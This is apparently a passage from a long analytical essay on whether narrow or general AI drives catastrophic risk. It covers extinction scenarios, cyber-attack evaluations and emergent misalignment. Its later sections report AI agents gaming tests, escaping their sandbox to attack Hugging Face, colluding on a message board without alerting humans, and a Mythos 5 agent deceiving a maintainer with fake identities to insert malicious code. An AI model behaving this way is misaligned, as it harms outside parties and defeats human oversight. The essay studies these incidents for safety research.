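*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND report from May 2025, examines how much harder that would be. Michael Vermeer, who led the three-person team, explains the work in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. The team tried to disprove its starting hypothesis, that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. It asked only whether an AI could kill everyone through nuclear war, disease or climate change, not whether it would want to.

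They concluded that nuclear war would probably not cause human extinction. Even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, some people would most likely survive the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter. They considered disease a plausible threat. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. A combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it reached, but communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to reach them too.

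Ordinary climate change wouldn't cause extinction either, because people could move towards the poles. Much stronger greenhouse gases might make the whole planet uninhabitable, but somebody would have to produce several hundred million tonnes of them without being stopped.

Vermeer lists four things an AI would need in order to cause extinction:

- It would have to adopt extinction as an objective.
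- It would need control of the physical systems involved, such as weapons or chemical plants.
- It would have to persuade people to help and conceal what it was doing for long enough.
- It would have to keep operating without human support as society collapsed, because finishing the job would take further action.

Human partners could supply the first two, and much of the third. They would be little help with the fourth, which begins when the people who run the power stations are dying. To meet it, an AI would have to repair machines, find survivors and respond to whatever they did, which would take both broad abilities and capable robots. The greenhouse-gas scenario might be a partial exception, because the gases would stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. But a group making them in secret would first need a vast industrial operation. So on RAND's analysis, a single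 narrow skill could contribute to extinction but almost certainly couldn't cause it.

The two thresholds therefore give different answers for the same scenarios. A nuclear war that humanity survived could easily kill far more than ten million people. The Existential Risk Observatory, a research group that criticised the study, notes that the RAND report treats two of its three nuclear routes as serious risks. In one, an AI deceives the people who can order a launch, and in the other, it gains unauthorised control of nuclear systems. The report also says that various human actors could plausibly carry out an attack with a new pathogen in the future.

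The Existential Risk Observatory's main objection in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025) is that an AI wouldn't need to kill everyone at the start. It would only have to take control, and could then cause extinction by any means and at any speed. The group compares this to the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed about 1,150 people and led the Netherlands, a country of nine million, to surrender.

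The comparison supports well the claim that taking control can require far fewer deaths than extinction, but it does little to show that a narrow system could take control. The Dutch surrendered to an invading army that could keep bombing, occupy the country and run it afterwards. To rule, an AI would need similar abilities, or human allies who had them. The Observatory also criticises RAND for considering only three kinds of threat. A superintelligence might find a fourth, but inventing one would take more than one skill, so this possibility strengthens the case that catastrophe requires general intelligence.

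The Noema essay reaches a similar view of extinction by considering three ways one species has wiped out another: competing for the same resources, hunting or overconsumption, and changing the climate or habitat. It argues that none applies to current AI, because people supply its energy and chips, it can't physically hunt anyone, and people control how much it affects the climate. Like Live Science, Noema doubts that a superintelligence would turn on people while it still depended on them. It expects that fully automating the work that keeps AI running will take a long time and give people many chances to intervene.

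RAND and Noema agree that an AI would have to manage without people. RAND treats this as an ability the AI needs in order to kill the last survivors, while Noema treats it mainly as a reason an intelligent AI wouldn't try. Noema's reason doesn't apply to misuse, because a group that wanted to kill everyone wouldn't care whether its software survived.

One of Noema's examples also supports the opposing side. The spread of land plants in the Late Devonian changed the atmosphere, which scientists believe helped cause a mass extinction of three-quarters of all species. Noema cites this to show that greater intelligence isn't what lets one species destroy another, but it also suggests that something with no intelligence can cause extinctions if it spreads widely and changes the environment. This is close to the self-copying technology that Critch and Krueger worry about, though the plants had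 millions of years to spread and nobody was trying to stop them.

The Noema essay argues that AI could cause mass death short of extinction without being superintelligent. Unexpected behaviour by an AI in an automated nuclear system could kill millions, and the essay considers this more likely with a flawed system than with a brilliant one. It gives the example of the doomsday machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, which needs no dangerous skill, as in Marcus's argument about access, because it sets off its bombs when a simple list of conditions is met.

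### Slow and indirect routes

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes between human extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment. Disempowerment could happen without an attack or a sudden failure, as in Sotala's scenario, where people hand over functions to AI one after another.

Kasirzadeh calls one version of this the accumulative hypothesis, in which many smaller harms from AI weaken society's ability to cope until a critical event causes an irreversible collapse. The Debrief's *Navigating Humanity's Greatest Challenge Yet* reports that she compares this to a frog in slowly heating water. On the alternative "decisive" view, one overwhelming event causes the catastrophe. Kasirzadeh sees no inherent reason to think the accumulative hypothesis is less likely, though that doesn't show that either is probable, and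 she accepts that her hypothesis needs further support.

The accumulative route doesn't require a general system, because separate programs for fraud, surveillance, propaganda and automated trading could each do part of the damage. But besides listing current harms, supporters of the argument have to explain why the harms would add up faster than people could repair them, and why a society that had recovered from wars and epidemics wouldn't recover from the critical event.

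A related idea is that AI can be a risk factor, meaning something that makes other catastrophes more likely. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) applies this idea to AI that exists now or may exist soon, without assuming AGI. The Federation of American Scientists takes a similar approach in *Converging Risks*. It expects AI to change how global dangers arise, spread and interact in biology, cyber operations, nuclear stability and military decisions.

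A small increase in annual risk can matter a lot if it lasts. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of nuclear war is 0.5% a year and that AI doubles it by spreading false alarms and giving leaders less time to think. The chance of war over thirty years would rise from about 14% to about 26%. The programs responsible might be quite simple. It would be very hard to measure the doubling beforehand, or to prove after a war that these programs had caused it.

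Content-selection algorithms, which choose what people see on social media, are the most familiar narrow systems in this group. Such an algorithm may do little more than predict which post will hold someone's attention, but it can influence politics because it selects posts billions of times a day. If it made voters angrier or more willing to believe false reports about a rival country, it could add to the risk of war without understanding either country. People and governments would still have to start the war, and newspapers and politicians inflamed hostility long before these algorithms existed. The algorithms are therefore better evidence that narrow AI can be a risk factor than that it can cause a catastrophe by itself.

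None of this fits neatly into either frame. A feed-ranking program isn't general and has no dangerous capability such as designing pathogens. An analyst who tested every AI system for dangerous skills could easily miss the program, because its harm depends on how many people use it and what they use it for.

Generality could still speed up the slow routes. People can replace a specialised program fairly easily if the rest of the organisation still works without it. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that handing decisions to AI isn't permanent disempowerment as long as people keep a realistic way to take them back. Taking decisions back would be harder if one general system ran the organisation and had replaced the staff who knew how to run it. Sienicki and Sienicki also warn that when many institutions depend on the same model, its failures can affect them all at once.

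### When people can supply the rest

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one expert group and a hundred unskilled groups want to carry out a biological attack, and that all of them have the same design tool. If the experts have a 50% chance of managing the rest of the project and each unskilled group has a 1% chance, there would be 1.5 successful attacks on average. Suppose everyone then gets a general assistant that is no better at design but helps with everything else. If it raised the experts' chance to 60% and each unskilled group's to 10%, the average would be 10.6. Knowing what the design tool can do is therefore nearly enough to estimate the risk from the experts, but not the total risk, because there are so many more unskilled groups.

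If the assistant made the beginners only 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the average would rise from 1.5 to 2. Hong and colleagues estimated the 1.4 figure for single tasks with mid-2025 models, so it can't show which case is closer to the truth. Repeating their trial with current models would be more informative than another test of how well a model designs sequences.

The same reasoning applies to other harms. A narrow capability could be enough for mass death when skilled people want to cause it, or when they have put a simple system in charge of something that can kill millions. It is unlikely to be enough for an AI with no human allies to take over deliberately, because nobody would make up for its missing skills. It is also unlikely to be enough for extinction, because the human helpers would die before the work was finished. The slow routes can begin with narrow systems, but whether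 they end in a permanent loss of control probably depends on how much of society's work AI can take over.

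## Whether dangerous capabilities arrive in narrow or general systems

Skilled attackers could do a great deal of harm with a program that was superhuman at one dangerous skill, but somebody would have to build it first. In biology, developers have already built specialised design models such as Evo. For other dangerous skills, a specialised program may never exist, because developers may reach the same skill by building a general model.

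### Where specialists led and where general models took over

Specialised systems led in chess, Go and protein structure prediction. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, AlphaGo beat one of the best Go players in 2016, and AlphaFold predicted the shapes of proteins far better than its rivals in an international contest in 2020. No general model at the time came close to any of these systems.

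In mathematics, general language models overtook specialized systems within a year. Google DeepMind's specialized systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, after people had translated the problems into a formal language. In 2025, language models solved five problems, reading them in ordinary English. In programming, DeepMind built AlphaCode specifically for contests in 2022, but programmers now mostly use general models, some with extra training on code.

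In computer security, too, narrow systems came first. In 2016 DARPA, the American defence research agency, held a contest for automatic hacking programs. The winner, Mayhem, then entered a contest against human teams and came last. In 2025 GPT-5, a general model, did better than about 90% of the human teams in two public hacking contests.

The difference probably comes from how easily developers can turn the task into a fixed problem with a score. Go has simple rules and a clear winner. Protein prediction has one kind of input and one kind of output, and biologists had spent decades measuring the right answers. A hacker, by contrast, has to read documentation, guess how an administrator set up a network, write code and try something else when it fails. Much of the useful knowledge is in ordinary text and code, which general models learn from anyway. If this is right, narrow programs will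 be strongest at dangerous tasks that resemble protein prediction, such as designing a molecule, and general models will lead in hacking and persuasion.

### The evidence from computer security

Computer security is the best test case because the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has repeatedly measured how well AI models attack simulated networks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes one simulation, The Last Ones, in which a model starts with access to a small company's network and has to complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that this would take a human 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview, a general model from Anthropic, became the first model to finish.

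AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* adds results for a later version of Mythos Preview and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The later version of Mythos Preview also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment, which the earlier version had failed to complete. AISI then built Zero Energy, a much harder network with strong security controls and no deliberate way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run. News' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026) gives the number of runs.

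| Simulated network | Model | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

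Every model in the table is general. The results show that general models reached this skill without anyone first building a specialised program that had it. They don't prove that a specialised attacker would have done worse, because AISI compared the models only with one another.

The models stood out most at combining skills. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reports that Mythos Preview performed about as well as its main rivals on beginner and apprentice tasks, which test one skill at a time. On The Last Ones, it completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic's greatest concern in its own testing was also the model's ability to combine skills. Mythos Preview could turn software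 flaws into small working attacks and then combine these into a complete one.

Small gains in reliability at each step can greatly raise the chance of completing a long attack. If all 32 steps were independent and the model had one try at each, it would need a 96.3% success rate per step to finish three times in ten, and 98.4% to finish six times in ten. Real attackers can retry, so these figures aren't estimates of Mythos Preview's reliability, but they show how a modest general improvement could look like a sudden new ability to take over networks.

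Zero Energy required experimentation as well as reliability. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that AISI gave the models only an objective, which was to get an administrator's credentials for the research part of the network. The models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, using knowledge of network protocols, operating systems and cryptography. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The work was much closer to research than to playing a board game, although it all fell within one field.

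The test was still easier than a real attack. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and one important Windows protection was off. A router misconfiguration also let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the result didn't prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation, but he thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. AISI told readers to treat the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

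The pace of improvement also makes it hard for specialised programs to keep a lead. AISI estimates the length of task a model can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, or almost a sixfold increase in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends, and AISI couldn't measure by how much because the models solved nearly all of its longest tasks. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, used a similar method and found a doubling every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

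OpenAI has its own danger level for this skill. As OpenAI defines it, a model is "Critical" in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions without human help:

- It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real-world critical systems and develop working attacks on them.
- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

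In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra became the first OpenAI model to receive this rating. SecurityWeek reports that in OpenAI's tests the model found two previously unknown flaws on its own, escaped a web browser's protective sandbox to run commands on the underlying computer, and combined several flaws to take full control of a hardened operating system. AISI's researchers later said that Zero Energy supported the rating. The second condition is a listed capability, but a system can meet it only by planning, inventing and recovering from failure, which are much of what people mean by generality.

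### Was the hacking skill trained for?

Anthropic says it didn't train Mythos Preview specifically to hack. If it had, the model's skill would be weak evidence about general models, because Anthropic might have got the same skill from a specialised program. Anthropic's security researchers described the skill as a by-product of general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, and *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic didn't train the model on security tasks. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests for such dangers, also linked the model's security skills to its reasoning in Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026).

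Other evidence fits this account. Anthropic's April system card describes "a striking leap" on many benchmarks, so the gain in hacking came with gains elsewhere. In September, the model with the strongest cyber skills Anthropic had released was also its most capable overall.

But outsiders can't inspect the training data, and "not trained on security" is hard to interpret for a model that learns to program. Programmers spend much of their time finding mistakes in code, and many security flaws are such mistakes, so training a model to program partly trains it to find security flaws. That makes it hard to build an excellent programmer that can't hack. The likelier way to limit the skill is to add safeguards after training. OpenAI, for example, trains its models to refuse, which leaves the underlying skill in place. It reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its tests of attempts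 to trick the model into cyber misuse, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### What correlated scores show

If one model's skills in many fields rise together, developers will tend to reach dangerous skills by making models better in general. Epoch AI, a research organisation, publishes a Capabilities Index that combines scores from many benchmarks into one number per model. thezvi, in *Claude Mythos #3*, explains that the index uses item response theory, a method that examiners also use to compare students who sat different tests. In its usual form, the predicted score is

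score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − d))).

Here θ is the model's overall ability, d is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply scores rise with ability. If a is 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%, a model two points above it 88%, and a model two points below it 12%. The method finds the values that best fit all the known scores.

This equation gives each model only one ability. If skill at hacking had nothing to do with skill at mathematics, a single θ would predict both badly. A good fit is therefore evidence that the skills are linked, but the existence of an index is not, because the method would produce a number for every model even if the fit were poor.

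thezvi notes that Anthropic, using its own version of the index, found a very clear upward trend over time, with Mythos Preview above it. A trend over time is limited evidence that models strong in one skill tend to be strong in others. Children's height and vocabulary both increase with age, but among children of the same age, height is a poor guide to vocabulary. AI skills could likewise rise together because each new generation of models has more computing power and better training data, even if models of the same generation had quite different strengths.

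Models of about the same age seem to have somewhat different strengths. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, converted Anthropic's figures to Epoch's scale and concluded that Claude models had gone from well below OpenAI's to narrowly ahead of them. thezvi agrees that the comparison is useful but thinks Claude models have particular weaknesses that lower their scores on that scale. If so, a single score doesn't capture all the differences between companies' models.

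For forecasting, though, it may not matter why the skills rise together. AISI finds that leading models have far surpassed PhD-level experts on its biology questions, are catching up fast in chemistry, and have improved at cyber tasks of every difficulty. Its February estimate of the doubling time for cyber tasks, 4.7 months, is close to the 4.2 months it calculated from software tests by METR, another evaluation organisation. A government that sees rapid progress in ordinary programming therefore has good reason to expect progress in hacking too, even if it can't tell whether a single underlying ability explains both.

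### Uneven but not narrow

Jaggedness, the unevenness of AI skill, is the best argument against treating ability as one number. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post and so a weak source, reports that Astra is well ahead of its rivals at offensive security but only third on an index of coding agents. It also reports that Astra came last of the models compared on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, when the models could use tools.

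Skill is uneven within computer security as well. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, but only 39% on a version that used flaws from the previous three months. The security firm Irregular tested Astra on real software and hardware and compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the success rates were:

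| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models did better on the Hard challenges than on the Medium ones, so Irregular's difficulty ratings didn't quite match how hard the challenges were for the models. Neither model solved an Elite challenge, which is another reason not to call Astra superhuman at hacking on this evidence.

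Because a general model's capabilities are uneven, they can reach dangerous levels years apart. In April, thezvi thought that Mythos Preview's cyber skills had crossed a threshold and become quite frightening, but that its other skills weren't yet comparably dangerous. Evaluators therefore can't safely replace separate tests with a single score.

But a jagged system can still be broad. Transformer predicted that the first society-wide risks would come from systems that were superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre at everything else. Astra fits the first part of that description better than the second, because even finishing last among the world's leading models on an extremely hard exam takes broad knowledge, and Astra can write software and explain biology in addition to attacking networks. Dangerous skill in computer security has arrived without a general superintelligence, which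 supports the capability lens. However, it arrived in broad models, so monitoring only specialised hacking programs would have missed it.

Narrow attack programs might still appear later, derived from general models. AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. It found that such models trailed the best closed models by less than the six to ten months it had measured for models from 2025. Haigh expects open models to match Astra's cyber skills during 2027. An attacker could then train a smaller model to imitate only an open model's hacking. Thousands of copies of the smaller model would be cheaper to run, but they would lack the broad knowledge that makes the original adaptable.

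### The case for specialists on cost

Some people still expect specialised systems to outcompete general ones because they are cheaper. They would bet that a thousand different narrow networks, with the same total data and computing power, would beat one general system at any real business or military task. A general model takes longer to train and check, and uses far more computing power per answer than a small specialised program. Generality used to save labour because engineers had to prepare the data and adjust the settings for every new specialised program, but that saving disappears if software can do that work.

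Whether a dangerous capability arrives in a narrow or a general system depends on how often somebody repeats the same task. Suppose, with invented figures, that a general model costs $1 billion to train and does a thousand jobs, so each job's share is $1 million. A specialised program for one job costs $5 million to train. Each use costs $1 with the general model and 5 cents with the specialised program. The specialised program becomes cheaper overall after about 4.2 million uses. An email provider's spam filter would pass that number quickly, but someone who wants to break into fifty companies would never reach it.

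Most attackers don't pay to train a general model either, because they can rent or download one. A successful run on Zero Energy costs $168, so they would have little reason to spend millions on training a narrow model. A state that wanted to scan every computer on the internet might train one, since it would repeat the same task billions of times. Cost therefore favours narrow systems for high-volume, unchanging tasks and general systems for the varied work that most attacks involve.

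General models can also get better at one task by learning others. A model that has learned to program, read manuals and reason about evidence already has most of what it needs for a new kind of attack, whereas a thousand separate networks would each have to learn these things. But training one system for everything may waste effort on skills a customer will never use and so raise its price, and small differences in price matter a great deal in competitive industries.

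Language models normally have frozen weights when people use them, but they can keep track of a plan by reading a written record of what they have done so far. In AISI's results, that was enough for Mythos Preview to carry out a 32-step attack. These results rebut a further argument that advocates of specialisation used to make, that narrow systems would be safe because developers freeze a network's weights before releasing it. The advocates reasoned that a frozen network can't form new memories, so it wouldn't know which steps of a plan it had already completed.

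Companies might also build general systems even if specialised ones were cheaper. Several openly aim for AGI, and investors have funded them on that basis. But a company that would spend $100 million on AGI partly for prestige might not spend $1 billion unless revenue from simpler products already covered it.

### Drexler's alternative to a single general agent

In 2019 Eric Drexler proposed a different picture of advanced AI, which he called comprehensive AI services. He expected companies to automate one task after another, including the tasks involved in developing AI. One service might suggest new designs, while others trained and tested them. Each would have a defined job, a budget and a deadline, and the development services would build any new service that people needed. He argued that together the services could eventually do anything a superintelligent agent could do, and that AI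 research could accelerate enormously without any single system that rewrote itself and pursued its own long-term goals.

Drexler argued that people wouldn't need general agents, even if they could be built, because AI services would already provide nearly everything an agent could offer and would be easier to control. A translation service, for example, doesn't need a plan to acquire money, and people could check its work before passing it to the next service.

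Later developments fit only half of this picture. Companies do sell AI as bounded services, but they often run many of them on the same general model. Anthropic's product Claude Security, for example, draws on the capabilities of Mythos 5.1. The product may be limited to one job, but the model behind it can do thousands of others. The limit comes from instructions, permissions and filters, which somebody could change without any new training.

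Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, had already argued in 2016 that tools come under pressure to become agents. His economic argument is that waiting for human approval is slow. If two firms use the same trading program, and one lets it trade on its own while the other has a person confirm every order, the first will usually get the better price. Competitors would then have to choose between giving up the checks and losing business.

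His technical argument is that choosing actions makes a system better at thinking. A tool answers the question it receives with the data it receives, while an agent can decide which data to look for, which experiment to run next and when to spend more effort on a difficult point. In Zero Energy, for example, the models made progress by testing their own guesses. A chatbot that could only advise a human hacker would have needed the human to run each experiment, which would have caused long delays with runs of 15 hours or more.

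This argument is convincing about autonomy but less so about breadth. AlphaZero chooses its own moves but can only play board games, and a trading agent may never need to know any virology. Pressure to remove human approval would turn narrow tools into narrow agents. They would become general only if the job kept requiring them to solve problems from other fields, as running a company would. Employers can also resist the pressure where mistakes are serious enough. A hospital, for example, may keep requiring a doctor's approval even if it slows treatment.

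### When narrow parts make a general system

Suppose a company has separate, narrow services for translation, programming, purchasing and laboratory planning. If a manager decides what each should do and passes results between them, the company can take on a wide range of projects, but the manager supplies the general intelligence, and the work stops if the manager leaves.

Now suppose a program replaces the manager. If it follows a fixed sequence, such as translating every order and then buying the parts, the system is still narrow, because it fails when an order needs a step outside the sequence. If the program can take an unfamiliar goal, choose useful services, notice a failure and try another approach, the whole system is general in the sense that matters here, even though most of its parts are narrow. Drexler's services would go further, because they could create the missing service.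 He accepted that such a system is general, and the subtitle of his report calls comprehensive AI services a form of general intelligence.

The arrangement can still be safer than a single agent. People can inspect what passes between services, refuse to connect some of them, and give the coordinating program a short deadline. A collection with no lasting goals has no obvious reason to resist being switched off. But these protections depend on how people connect the services and how much authority they give the coordinator, and testing each service alone wouldn't measure either. A purchasing service that can order any chemical and a planning service that can schedule any experiment may each pass such tests, yet together be able to prepare a weapon that neither could alone.

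A collection of narrow systems can also do great damage without a coordinator, as Critch and Krueger's prepotent technology might. For example, trading programs from many firms can together drive a market down even though no firm intends it.

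## Whether general systems behave in ways a capability list misses

When AISI tested models on Zero Energy, it told them to break into a network and counted how often they succeeded. The results show what could happen if somebody gave a model that order, but not what the same model would do if a different task turned out to be impossible and breaking into a network looked like a way around the problem.

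### What a system can do and what it tends to do

The chance that a system causes a particular harm in one run is the product of two probabilities:

P(harm) = P(the system tries) × P(it succeeds, if it tries)

A capability test measures how likely a system is to succeed at a task when evaluators tell it to try. Whether the system would try on its own depends on its tendencies, which researchers call propensities. In a case of misuse, a person directs the system, so an analyst can learn most of what they need to know about it from a capability score. To assess loss of control, the analyst needs to know both how likely the system is to attempt something harmful on its own and how likely it is to succeed.

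The same model can have very different tendencies in different settings. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks systems outside its assignment during hacking exercises. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products, rather than the bare instructions it gives to research models. The product software may have blocked some routes of attack, but the model's skill hadn't changed.

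Rare tendencies are hard to measure, even when heavy use makes them appear every day. Suppose a model attempts something dangerous once in 10,000 runs and customers start a million runs a day. That is about a hundred dangerous attempts a day, and making them a hundred times rarer would still leave about one a day. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 10,000, evaluators would need about 30,000 runs with no dangerous attempts, under conditions that resemble real use.

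Narrow programs have tendencies too. One of the most common is reward hacking, in which a system earns a good score without doing the task properly. About ten years ago, OpenAI described a program that had learned to play a boat-racing game by driving in circles to collect points, never finishing the race. The program could only steer the boat, so its cheating affected nothing outside the game. A general system with the same tendency has many more ways to cheat, and some could affect people who have nothing to do with the task.

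### Narrow training with broad effects

Developers often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it a little more on a particular kind of example. Sometimes this changes far more of the model's behavior than they intended. In the best-known case, researchers trained a chatbot to write code with hidden security flaws, and it then gave hostile or harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

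Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that misalignment from narrow training is broad but uneven, so a model may answer some questions much worse than others. They tried different training schedules for one of the narrow tasks, but found no strong examples of a model learning it equally well while behaving better elsewhere. They also compared the models' internal activity before and after training. The shift on the training examples was moderately to highly similar to the shift on unrelated test questions, which suggests that much the same internal change underlies both.

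Training on one task can spoil a model's behavior on others only if the model does many things. A chess program trained on bad moves would play bad chess, but it has no other behavior to spoil. A threshold for hacking skill would miss this change in a general model, because the model's answers get worse on subjects that a hacking test doesn't cover.

The effect may still be predictable. Zhang and colleagues measured a model's internal activity on particular questions before the narrow training, and could partly predict from it how badly the model would answer them afterward. No list of dangerous skills includes this measurement. The experiments are also a long way from a catastrophe, because researchers chose the harmful training data on purpose and a hostile answer is much less dangerous than a hostile action.

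### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models took harmful actions that nobody had asked for. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skill with ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises in which an agent has to attack a practice program through one specified flaw. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone and without access to the open internet. Between 11 and 13 July, some of them broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and downloaded four of its private code repositories. OpenAI didn't link the attack to its agents until 20 July.

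Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 records of agents' work, including chains of thought, the text a model writes while it works through a problem. Their descriptions of what an agent knew or wanted rely on that text. Their paper, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), reports that about 1,200 agents found one another through an internal service and turned it into a message board. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

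Many of the exercises were impossible because the specified flaw couldn't give an attacker what the exercise demanded. The agents soon worked out what the correct answers would be without solving the exercises. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would read the record of their work and fail any agent that had found the answer in the wrong way. They spent days looking for ways to fool this grader. OpenAI had never installed one, so they could have passed by handing in the answers.

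Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grading worked. They had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. The model classified 97 as interested in the grader and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' work. Learning about the grader was the main motive for about 60 of them. OpenAI gives more weight to the search for solutions, but in both accounts the agents were trying to pass a test.

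The agents also organised themselves. One became a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Others ran experiments likely to ruin their own chance of passing, because the results might help the rest. One agent with most of its working time left hesitated to do this but agreed after others urged it to. Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached some goals that no single agent of similar ability could have.

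Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. One agent refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher for access to a dataset because it would mean manipulating a person, and the agent that had proposed it dropped the idea. But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that actually alerted one.

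### What a hacking score would have predicted

A high hacking score would have been good reason to expect that these models could get into a company's systems if they tried. But no one could have predicted from that score that agents ordered to attack a practice program would attack a real company, recruit one another, and try to falsify records of their work. The score would also have understated what the agents could do together, since such tests usually measure one agent at a time.

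Other information would have been more useful than a capability list. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 exercises had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the exercises discussed on the message board. An unsolved exercise was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to join the board if OpenAI let them work longer.

The behavior had started in training, during work unrelated to hacking. On 8 May, an agent that had to complete a spreadsheet couldn't open the files it needed, so it attacked an internal service to try to reach the internet. Four days later, another agent left a note on the same service asking whether anyone had a missing file of protein data. OpenAI found that agents tried to probe systems outside their tasks more often during one of the training runs behind the research model. Training had rewarded some of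 these attempts. OpenAI believes the improvised cooperation grew out of training in which models worked together through an official tool.

People could have anticipated trouble by watching what the models did. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes how OpenAI missed several such signs. On 27 June, for instance, staff traced a security alert to agents using the message board, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. Recognizing these signs did not require a theory of general intelligence. Someone who expected general systems to find unexpected routes would have been less surprised in July, but that expectation is too vague to help a company decide which service to lock down.

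A defender of the capability lens could reply that nobody needed to predict how the agents would behave. A company that knows its models can break out of a test should build the test as if they will, so a capability score is enough to set the level of security, whatever the models tend to do. This is a strong reply for laboratories, and OpenAI has since adopted a similar policy, designing its research systems on the assumption that any part of them may be compromised. The reply is weaker once people use the model, because a customer who wants an agent to manage email or repair software has to give it access to real accounts, and must then rely partly on how it tends to behave.

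### Nineteen actions in a British test

Later the same month, AISI had a smaller incident of its own. It ran seven models on two simulated networks, 122 times in all, and stopped on 28 July when its security team noticed unusual data leaving one of the machines. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 actions across 10 runs that went beyond the test and targeted real people or organisations.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
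|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The difference between Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol looks large, but the runs weren't independent. A single agent took most of the actions in one long effort, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. The table also can't separate tendency from skill, because a less capable model might have had the same idea but been unable to act on it.

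In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It looked up the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one of the maintainers to accept the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

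A threshold for hacking skill would have been an even poorer guide here than in the OpenAI case. AISI set the agent a computer problem, and when the agent got stuck, it turned to persuading a stranger, which a specialised hacking program could not have done. An evaluator using a list like Sotala's could have scored the model on both hacking and social manipulation, but neither score would have shown that the model would switch from one to the other.

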